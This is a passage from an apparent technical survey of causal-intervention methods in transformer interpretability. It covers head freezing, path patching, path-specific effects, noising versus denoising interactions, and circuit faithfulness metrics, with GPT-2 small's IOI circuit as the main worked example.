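|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both free | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both held at clean values | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only *B* held | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

*A*'s direct effect is 4 and its total effect is 3, but the fall is 6 when only *B* is frozen. *C* also depends on *A*, and *B*'s gain had hidden *C*'s loss. Freezing only the helpful responders removes the gains and leaves the losses, so the result can lie outside the range between the direct and total effects. Something similar may be happening in the 12B model. The net response of all its remaining heads was only 0.07, yet preventing the selected heads from responding caused a loss of 0.30. Gupta and colleagues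 suggest that opposing changes partly cancel in the net response, but they have not tested this.

### States that no input produces

If we remove the name movers and freeze the backups, the later layers receive the output that the backups produce when the name movers are intact, but not the name movers' own output. Perhaps no prompt would produce this combination, so the model's response to it may not be evidence of how the model normally works.

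Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that intervening on a network commonly produces unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r*, and an intervention combines the first neuron's value at the right edge with the second neuron's value at the top. Each value occurs naturally, but the combination lies √2 · *r* from the centre, outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, though they did not test freezing.

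They worry mainly about what they call hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but that an intervention can activate. In a small example, they add the average difference between two classes to an activation from class B, and the network's answer changes to A as expected. But in one of the two cases, the change comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of class A, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use on those examples. An unnatural state can also seem harmless in one context and change the output in another.

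One reply is that researchers use freezing experiments to study mechanism, not natural behaviour. The components compute functions that are defined for any input, so there is a definite answer to what the score would be if the backups had not reacted, even if no prompt produces that situation. Grant and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim the researcher wants to support.

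The reply is convincing when all later components are held, because the altered stream then goes only to the final normalization and unembedding, where there is no hidden pathway to activate. The objection is stronger when only selected heads are held, because many non-linear components still process the unusual stream. Some of the extra 0.57 in GPT-2 small, or of the excess over the removed contribution in Pythia, could come from these components malfunctioning. The controls with random heads, or with heads that respond little, do not rule this out, because holding a head that would hardly have moved also leaves the stream almost unchanged. A stricter control would shift the held heads' outputs by the same distance in an unrelated direction.

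But the objection applies to ordinary ablation too. No prompt makes three name movers output exactly zero, and a backup that is nearly inactive until that happens nearly fits Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway. Freezing the backup at its clean output closes that pathway, so it may be the more natural way to measure what the name movers write on ordinary prompts. A researcher who wants to measure how much the backups protect the model has to let them react, and should check that the reaction is about as large with other prompts and with replacement values that the name movers actually produce.

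## Measuring the effect along a chosen path

Freezing a head blocks its response to changes arriving by every route. To study a single route, researchers use path patching, in which they alter what one component sends to chosen receivers and leave its other connections at their original values. Wang and colleagues developed the technique to trace the IOI circuit. It shows whether the S-inhibition heads work by influencing the name movers or by writing a name themselves, which ordinary patching left unresolved.

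### Four passes through the model

Suppose the sender is S-inhibition head 7.9 and the receivers are the queries of the three name movers. The original prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The procedure has four passes:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same on the original prompt.
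3. Run the original prompt again, but give head 7.9 its output from the new prompt. Hold every other head at its output from pass 2, and let the MLP layers and normalizations recompute. Record the queries that the name movers would now use.
4. Run the original prompt once more with head 7.9 intact. Overwrite only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones, and let everything else compute as usual.

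The effect along the path is how much the logit difference falls from pass 2 to pass 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Pass 3 restricts how the change gets from the sender to the receivers, but pass 4 doesn't restrict what happens after that, so the result is a total effect from the receivers onward. If the altered queries make the name movers attend to the wrong name, the backups and the negative name movers can still respond, and the measured effect includes their response.

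Path patching also ignores interactions among the receivers. Head 9.9 is in an earlier layer than head 10.0, so a change in its output would normally affect 10.0's query. In path patching it doesn't, because the researcher computes that query with 9.9 frozen. Wang and colleagues gave this as their reason for using ordinary patching when they studied which signals the S-inhibition heads carry.

### Working back from the answer

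To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started with the output as the receiver and repeated the procedure with each head as the sender. The heads that mattered became the receivers in the next round.

| Receivers | Heads with a marked effect |
|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (name movers); 10.7 and 11.10 (negative name movers) |
| Name movers' queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (S-inhibition heads) |
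| S-inhibition heads' values | 0.1 and 3.0 (duplicate-token heads); 5.5 and 6.9 (induction heads) |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 (weaker versions of the same two types) |
| Induction heads' keys, just after the first "John" | 2.2 and 4.11 (previous-token heads) |

Patching the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries at once made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". This is direct evidence that the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend.

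Wang and colleagues tested the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads, and found no significant effect through the queries. For the name movers, they tested only the queries, because they reasoned that the values mostly copy the names and that the key for "Mary" comes too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. Both arguments are plausible, but this search would not have found a head that acted on the name movers through their keys.

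Separating the inputs also revealed opposing effects. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but seem to hurt it through those heads' keys. Ordinary patching of either duplicate-token head would measure only the net effect.

### Direct paths that run through MLP layers

In the first round of their search, Wang and colleagues measured each head's "direct effect" on the logits. They froze only the other heads, so a "direct" path can pass through any number of MLP layers. Suppose a head's output directly adds 4 to the answer's logit, and a later MLP layer responds to that output by subtracting 1. Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 4, while path patching gives it 3 because it includes the MLP layer's response.

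Path patching also takes the head's replacement output from another prompt and recomputes the normalization scale, and direct logit attribution does neither.

The route through the MLP layers may matter more for earlier heads, because more MLP layers come after them. Five come after the attention heads of layer 7, but only one comes after those of layer 11. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLP layers closely, but they found that the model could still do the task with any single MLP layer except the first removed, though not with all the later ones removed together. These routes may therefore carry part of a head's effect. To measure only the effect of what the head itself writes, a researcher has to freeze the MLP layers as well.

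### Mediation or rescaling

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish a component that passes on a signal from one that adjusts it. Two toy networks show how this works. In both, *A* outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

In "Relay", *B* outputs *A*/2 and the score is *B*, so *A* affects the score only through *B*. In "Damper", *B* outputs −*A*/2 and the score is *A* + *B*, so *A* affects the score both directly and through *B*. The clean score is 2 in both networks.

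| What receives *A* = 0 | Fall in Relay | Fall in Damper |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that reads *A* | 2 | 2 |
| Only the output | 0 | 4 |
| Only *B* | 2 | −2 |

Ordinary patching of *A* gives an effect of 2 in both Relay and Damper. Path patching shows that *A* has no direct route to the output in Relay, while in Damper it has a strong direct effect that *B* partly cancels.

In this example, patching *B* would also have revealed the difference, because it lowers the score by 2 in Relay and raises it by 2 in Damper. But *B* usually reads more than *A*. Suppose that Damper's *B* also adds 4 on the clean prompt, using information from elsewhere in the sentence. *B*'s clean output is then 2, so patching *B* lowers the score by 2, as in Relay. The effect of patching *A* is still 2. Only the path effects, which remain 4 and −2, distinguish the two networks.

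Noising and denoising can require different numbers of paths. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. The connections run from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Denoising the first and third is enough to restore the answer, because the restored word then reaches the neuron through the head. In a noising experiment, all three have to stay clean to preserve the answer.

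### Rewriting the network as a tree

Wang and colleagues tested one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, and residual connections:

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path. They give each appearance its own label:

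*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

This is equivalent to copying every shared part of the network until the graph becomes a tree. A researcher can then change *x*₃ alone, which alters only the path through *f*₀ and then *f*₁. If all four inputs are the same, the output matches that of the original network.

The formula also shows why path effects need not sum to the total effect. Let *f*₀(*x*) = *x* and *f*₁(*z*) = *z*², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean score is 2² + 1 + 1 = 6, and the corrupted score is 0.

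| Path corrupted | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| *x* → *f*₀ → *f*₁ → output | 3 |
| *x* → *f*₁ → output | 3 |
| *x* → *f*₀ → output | 1 |
| *x* → output | 1 |
| All four together | 6 |

The separate effects add up to 8 because two of the paths meet inside *f*₁, which is non-linear, so the effect of corrupting one depends on the value carried by the other. Corrupting *x*₃ lowers the score by 3 if *x*₂ is clean, but by only 1 if *x*₂ is already corrupted. If a researcher corrupts the paths one after another, the falls in score add up to 6, but corrupting the first of these two paths lowers the score by 3 and corrupting the second lowers it by 1, whichever order is chosen.

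Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the tree to test explanations. They list the paths that are important according to an explanation, give every other path input from a different text, and check how much the output changes. In one test, they studied two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. After the lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so", such a head helps the model predict "bad" because "bad" followed the first "so".

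In the simplest account, the head's query contains only the current word, its value contains only the word to be copied, and its key contains only what a previous-token head has put there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored this account on 100,000 passages of web text. A score of 100% means the loss at every token matches the original model's. A score of 0% means the account does no better than replacing everything that passes through the two induction heads.

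| Paths kept | Score |
|---|---|
| The simplest account | 28.2% |
| Also the same words, relayed by any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Also up to three recent words in the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head favour words seen earlier | 73.5% |

They found the last addition by looking at the words on which the restricted model did worse. One of the two heads was also raising the probability of words that had already appeared, regardless of what came just before them. The simplest account describes a real mechanism, but it leaves out most of what the two heads do on ordinary text.

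A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. If five components compute the same answer and the output is their majority vote, the paths through any three of them will score 100%. Similarly, a set of paths that omits a backup component can score well as long as the primary component is intact.

An explanation can also leave out paths that cancel. If *f*₀(*x*) is close to −*x*, the path through *f*₀ and the path around it each have a large effect on the output, but together they have almost none. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed all the unimportant paths from the same replacement text, which preserves this cancellation. They regard this as an advantage because it gives a simpler explanation of the behaviour. But the explanation holds only for texts on which the two paths cancel. A researcher interested in how one component erases another's output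 would want to patch the two paths separately.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Statisticians have a general theory of such interventions. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, arrange them in a hierarchy:

- A node intervention gives a variable one value for everything that depends on it. Ordinary patching is an example.
- An edge intervention sets the value that a variable sends along one connection, so different connections can carry different values. Separating *A*'s two routes in Damper takes an edge intervention.
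- A path intervention sets a variable's value for the purposes of one whole route, even if that route shares its first steps with others.

Every node intervention is an edge intervention that sends the same value along all of a variable's connections. Every edge intervention is likewise a path intervention, but neither converse holds.

Outside computing, intervening on an edge takes some ingenuity. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking affects heart disease only through nicotine, a person who smokes them counts as a non-smoker for heart disease but as a smoker in other respects.

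Path interventions are harder because they can require one variable to take two values at once. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives an example involving AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In the example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients got the antibiotics they would have had without it. We would have to use a patient's pneumonia status with AZT for pneumonia's direct effect on survival, but their status without AZT for its effect on the prescription.

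A variable that must take two values at once in this way is called a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues prove that it prevents estimation even when researchers can run every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. The problem arises when a variable responds to the treatment and has both an open route and a blocked route to the outcome. In their example, AZT also causes headaches, but these do not create the problem because they affect survival only through painkillers.

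A made-up case shows why experiments don't help. Suppose that the pneumonia rate is 50% with or without AZT, that doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and that pneumonia kills only patients who don't get antibiotics. In one population, the same people get pneumonia whether or not they take AZT. In another, AZT prevents pneumonia in everyone who would otherwise have had it and causes it in everyone else. Every trial gives the same results in both populations, because no patient can be observed both with and without AZT.

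Suppose everyone takes AZT, but each patient gets antibiotics only if they would have gotten them without AZT. In the first population, the antibiotics go to the right patients and everyone survives. In the second, they go only to the wrong ones and half the patients die. The survival rate depends on how each patient's outcomes with and without AZT are related, and no trial observes both outcomes in the same patient.

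*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) notes that researchers can always estimate the effects of edge interventions on the treatment if they observe all the relevant variables and the unobserved influences on each variable are independent. Under the same assumptions, a recanting witness can make other path-specific effects impossible to estimate. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) presents a newer method that avoids nested counterfactuals and makes questions about mediation testable in future trials. It proves that this method remains closely linked to the one based on nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness.

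### Why a network can carry both values

Transformers have many potential recanting witnesses because of the residual stream. Head 9.9, for example, writes to the stream once, and its output goes both to the final sum and to every later layer. If a researcher changes the prompt and wants to measure only the effect that goes through head 9.9 and then head 10.7, they have to give 10.7 the new output of 9.9 and use the old output everywhere else. The same holds for any component whose output some later component reads.

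Here, though, the researcher can save both values, so there is no need to estimate how they are related. To isolate the path, the researcher adds the difference between the two outputs to the stream only where head 10.7 reads it. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen say one might construct such joint responses for logic gates in a digital circuit, and a neural network on a computer is similar.

The four-pass procedure gives each MLP layer between the sender and the receivers two values. In pass 3, these layers respond to the altered sender, which produces the values used for the receivers. In pass 4, they compute from the intact sender, which produces the values used for the rest of the network.

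### Isolating one path among very many

The drawback of this precision is the large number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through a model with only 156 components. Distinguishing token positions, or queries from keys and values, would give many more.

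Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, measure single paths from input to output and search for the ones that matter. (The name stands for "isolating path effects".) For a path that goes through *a*, *b* and *c* to the output, let *r* be what each component reads in the clean run. They pass the change along one step at a time:

Δ*a* = *a*'s replacement output − *a*'s clean output

Δ*b* = *f*_b(*r*_b + Δ*a*) − *f*_b(*r*_b)

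Δ*c* = *f*_c(*r*_c + Δ*b*) − *f*_c(*r*_c)

Then they add Δ*c* to the final stream and measure the new score. Component *c* receives only the change in *b*, even though *a* also writes to the stream that *c* reads. All other paths keep their clean values.

A search can avoid testing every path by starting at the output and working backwards, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a full path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. The assumption can fail when two full paths share an ending and have opposite effects, because the effects can cancel, making the ending look unimportant and causing the search to drop both paths.

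The search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit for the IOI task but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark for finding circuits. With replacement values from a second prompt, it scored 2.24 on GPT-2 small, close to the best listed score of 2.30. It scored only 0.35 for the same task on the larger Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.63 for the best method and 0.28 for random selection. The researchers suspect that their search found too few paths in the deeper model.

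The benchmark ranks edges, so it can't show whether measuring whole paths is worthwhile. Brunello and colleagues had to score each edge by adding up the scores of the paths that include it, which discards the information that distinguishes their method from edge patching.

### Hiding the retrieval heads from their backups

Researchers can also use a path intervention to investigate what triggers compensation. When Gupta and colleagues removed retrieval heads from Pythia models, selected backup heads increased their contribution to the answer. One simple explanation is that the backup heads read the retrieval heads' output and contribute more when it is missing.

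To test this, they subtracted the retrieval heads' output only from the input to the selected backups, so every other component still received it. If the backups were responding to the missing output itself, this path cut should have triggered them. Their average contribution rose after a full ablation, but after the path cut it hardly changed or fell slightly.

The copy-suppression heads, which normally write against the answer, behaved differently. Their contribution became more favourable to the answer when Gupta and colleagues cut the same connection to them, so these heads do respond to what they read directly from the retrieval heads.

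Gupta and colleagues consider the result consistent with the backups responding to changes in the wider computation. For example, other heads or MLP layers might read the retrieval heads' output and pass on something that suppresses the backups. The cut would leave those routes intact. It is stricter in this respect than the path patching of Wang and colleagues, which would have let the MLP layers between the retrieval heads and the backups react too. The two methods could therefore give different answers without either being wrong.

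The result also doesn't rule out a role for the direct connection, whose effect may depend on what the other paths carry, as with the two paths that meet in *f*₁. For example, the backups may respond only when the retrieval heads' output is missing and the rest of the stream has also changed. The complementary experiment would ablate the retrieval heads' output everywhere except in the backups' input. If the backups still responded fully, the direct connection would be unnecessary for the response. If they didn't, the missing output would be part of what triggers it.

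## Testing whether the effects add up

Researchers split the effect of a prompt change into a part that goes through a head and a part that avoids it. They also add up the effects of single heads to judge a whole circuit. In both cases, the sum can differ from the actual effect when later components combine their inputs non-linearly, as with the two paths that met in *f*₁. A researcher can check the split with only four runs of the model.

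### Four runs

Take one attention head *M* and one pair of prompts. The head adds its output to a residual stream that also holds what earlier layers and the other heads in its layer wrote. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call everything in that sum except the head's own output the bypass. Later components read only the sum, and the researcher can take each of its two parts from either prompt:

| | Head's clean output | Head's corrupted output |
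|---|---|---|
| Clean bypass | *Y*(*a*) | *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) |
| Corrupted bypass | *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) | *Y*(*a*′) |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row. Both make the same change to the head, but in different surroundings, so they estimate different quantities, and the interaction is the difference between them.

The total effect of the input is the change from the bottom-right run to the top-left one. The step up the right-hand column is the natural, or pure, direct effect. The step left along the top row is the total indirect effect, which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. So

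total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction

and the two pure effects make up the total by themselves only if the interaction is zero.

The residual stream gives every component a bypass, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by choosing a different component.

### How far noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They used actual patching, not gradient estimates. For each task they ranked the heads by their average effect under each method and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

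| Task | What differs in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | Which name is which | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word that bears on gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | Two digits of a year | 0.513 |
| IOI, new names | All the names, and no name repeats | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01. Agreement was even lower in some larger models. The correlation was 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

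Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the two prompts are. The best evidence is the pair of IOI results, which come from the same model and task. The number of changed words is only a rough guide, since the gender prompts differ by a single word and still give 0.603. A rank correlation counts every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the methods disagree about the important heads, although they do for IOI with new names.

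### What makes the interaction large

Let Ψ(*z*) be the score as a function of *z*, the residual stream that the head writes to. Let δ_M be the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that if Ψ is smooth, as it is in these models,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ *H̄* δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖*H*‖

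*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. It measures curvature, meaning how much the slope in one direction changes as we move in another. The stream's values in the four runs form the corners of a parallelogram. *H̄* is the average of *H* over that parallelogram, and the maximum in the second line is taken over the same region.

The interaction is therefore small if the change of prompt barely changes either the head or the bypass, or if the rest of the network responds to both almost linearly. In the toy network Gate, the score is *A* × *G*, so the relevant second derivative is 1. *A* changes by 4 and *G* by 1, so the interaction is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, as before. In the version of Backup without the floor, the score is linear, so the interaction is zero.

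To check how the interaction depends on distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

The formula also explains why the interaction is usually absent from models built by Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these models because the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr gives each program variable separate directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if one operation uses the patched variable together with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of the 129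 Tracr programs in a benchmark called InterpBench, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair. A method that confuses total and pure indirect effects could therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

### Three kinds of head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in detail, using 1,000 prompt pairs with new names in each corrupted prompt. They patched each head at all positions. The ranks below order the 144 heads from the most positive effect to the most negative.

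| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank, denoising | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
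| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The name movers have large pure indirect effects and negative interactions. Head 9.9 raises the score by 2.575 when the rest of the network is processing the corrupted prompt, but noising it on the clean prompt lowers the score by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6 raises the score. Five of the eight backups also have negative interactions, including the four that most resemble name movers. But a negative interaction doesn't show which other heads a head interacts with, and three of those four hardly respond when the name movers are removed.

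The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads act almost only through interaction. The S-inhibition heads are similar, though some have small pure effects of up to 0.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that no name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so a restored signal about repetition has no repeated name to act on. "Mary" and "John" also don't appear in the corrupted prompt, so redirecting a name mover's attention there can do little to favour one over the other, and only a head that itself carries the name can restore the answer alone.

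The negative name movers have negative pure effects and positive interactions, so they do less harm on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. The difference is tiny for head 11.10.

These signs are for averages. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure indirect effect across prompt pairs exceeded its mean.

The 26 highest-ranked heads include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads under noising and 14 under denoising. The noising list includes all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads but omits name mover 9.6 and backups 9.0, 10.2 and 11.9. The denoising list includes those four, but only 5.5 of the nine earlier heads. Together the two lists contain 23 of the circuit's heads. The missing three are the negative name movers and backup 11.2, which have negative effects under both methods, so finding them requires ranking heads by the absolute size of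 their effects. This would also move 9.6 from 142nd to ninth in the noising list.

### AND, OR and addition

Heimersheim and Nanda had already described a simpler version of this disagreement. Suppose a component *C* responds to *A* and *B*, and the corrupted prompt switches both off. If *C* requires both inputs, as in the toy network Gate, they form an AND gate, and only noising shows that *A* matters. If either input is enough, they form an OR gate, which resembles Backup, and only denoising shows that *A* matters. Noising tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the network is intact, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is corrupted. A head that depends on an earlier head can form an AND gate with it, and a head and its backup can form an OR gate.

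If *C* simply adds its inputs, both methods give the same answer. For an output of 1 from each active input or gate, the effects of *A* are:

| *C* computes | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* AND *B* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *A* OR *B* | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *A* + *B* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and addition if both do.

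One test of the classification removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For addition, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, as one would expect of backups. The AND connections usually came from heads with different roles, as one would expect of successive steps.

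The sorting depends on both searches being equally strict. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some of the extra ones will look like AND connections when they belong to a sum. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections, a convention they can't derive from the model. Real heads also needn't fit any of the three types. Head 9.9, with effects of 2.575 and 0.294, is closest to an OR gate, but noising it still lowers performance. Head 9.6 fits none of them, because its effect changes sign.

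### From single heads to groups

If a researcher noises two components together, the score falls by

total indirect effect of *A* + total indirect effect of *B* + cross-interaction of *A* and *B*

The cross-interaction is the amount by which *A*'s effect changes once *B* is already corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend this to groups of any size, where the fall in the score is the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Three components have four such subsets, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. Single-head scores, even with each head's own interaction included, can't be used to predict a group's effect. Gong and colleagues use the same kind of expansion to describe how a head's effect changes after others are removed.

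The signs are the reverse of those in the last table, so they are easy to misread. Two inputs to an OR gate have no effect separately and an effect of 1 together, so their cross-interaction is +1, while for an AND gate it is −1.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads had negative cross-interactions, as expected of successive steps. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions, although the heads in these pairs are not substitutes for each other. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 shrinks the harmful effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to −0.62. Head 10.7 depends on head 8.6 too, and their cross-interaction is positive only because the effect that shrinks is negative. A researcher has to know the signs of the single effects before reading a cross-interaction as AND or OR.

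Measuring cross-interactions can also correct an existing account of a circuit. Earlier research had described the first MLP layers in the Greater-Than circuit as mostly a chain, each relying on those before it. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. But ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two layers' functions seem to overlap. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) adds a little evidence from a larger model, reporting relative interactions of 0.066 to 0.327 for three circuits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

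The most striking case is the whole IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave different sets of heads their values from the corrupted prompt and measured the fall in the logit difference:

| Heads corrupted | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting every head lowered the score less than corrupting the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the circuit and the other 118 heads acted independently, corrupting all the heads would have lowered the score by 6.19, so their cross-interaction is about −2.5. The other heads raise the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but when it is corrupted they lower the score by about 1.1, pushing the model towards the wrong name.

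Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had found something similar when they removed connections instead of heads. In both the IOI and Greater-Than tasks, removing the complete model had less effect than removing only the circuit when they replaced activations with values from a matched prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The result therefore depends on mixing two prompts in one run as well as on the circuit. When only the circuit's heads are corrupted, the remaining heads still process the original sentence and react to inputs that don't match it, a conflict that largely disappears when every head is corrupted.

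### What this does to faithfulness scores

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the loss in such a test is the total indirect effect of the components outside the circuit, taken as a group. For the IOI circuit, this effect is 1.44 and includes every cross-interaction among the 118 heads outside the circuit. It can therefore be small either because those heads do little or because their effects cancel.

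Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four ways to test a circuit by patching. Each corresponds to one of the effects defined earlier, with a group of components as the mediator:

| Prompt | Components replaced | Result if the circuit is right | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit | The score collapses | Total indirect effect of the circuit |
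| Corrupted | The circuit | The score recovers | Pure indirect effect of the circuit |
| Clean | Everything else | The score holds | Total indirect effect of the rest |
| Corrupted | Everything else | The score stays low | Pure indirect effect of the rest |

A circuit that passes one test can fail another. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that preserves the score needs only one input to each OR gate, so it can omit every backup. The smallest set whose removal destroys the score needs only one input to each AND gate. They also searched for circuits using noising and denoising together. Removing these circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Both kinds preserved the score about equally well, so an ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the difference.

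Negative components can also make faithfulness scores misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may match the full model exactly. A circuit may also outperform the model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Faithfulness also does not always decline steadily as a circuit shrinks; it moved both up and down when Shi and colleagues removed connections from the IOI circuit one by one. Comparing the full probability distributions of the circuit and the model is a partial remedy because it penalizes any deviation, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

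Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choice of ablation as well as on the circuit. Interactions between components explain part of this dependence, because the replacement values determine how far the activations move and what state the other components are in.

### When the effects did add up

Vig and colleagues had found much better agreement in their study of gender bias. For attention heads, the pure direct and pure indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, a result they called surprising in such a non-linear model. They also compared the total and pure indirect effects of every head on every sentence. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, and explained 78% of the variance. Across several sizes of GPT-2, the effect of patching all the heads together differed from the sum of their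 separate effects by 0.7% to 11.3%.

The curvature formula suggests that this is because the change was small. The sentences in each pair differ only in "she" and "he", and in GPT-2 small the swap raised the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities by only about a quarter. Most smooth functions are nearly straight over a change this small. The finding is sound for these prompts, but it gives little reason to expect the same for prompts that change the model's answer completely.

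Whether effects add up also depends on the scale of the score. Contributions that add in the logits multiply in Vig and colleagues' ratio of probabilities. The interaction is 81 if a head and its bypass each multiply the ratio by 10, but only 0.01 if each multiplies it by 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the interaction is zero in both cases. Researchers can therefore compare interactions only if they use the same score.

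### Whether to remove the interaction

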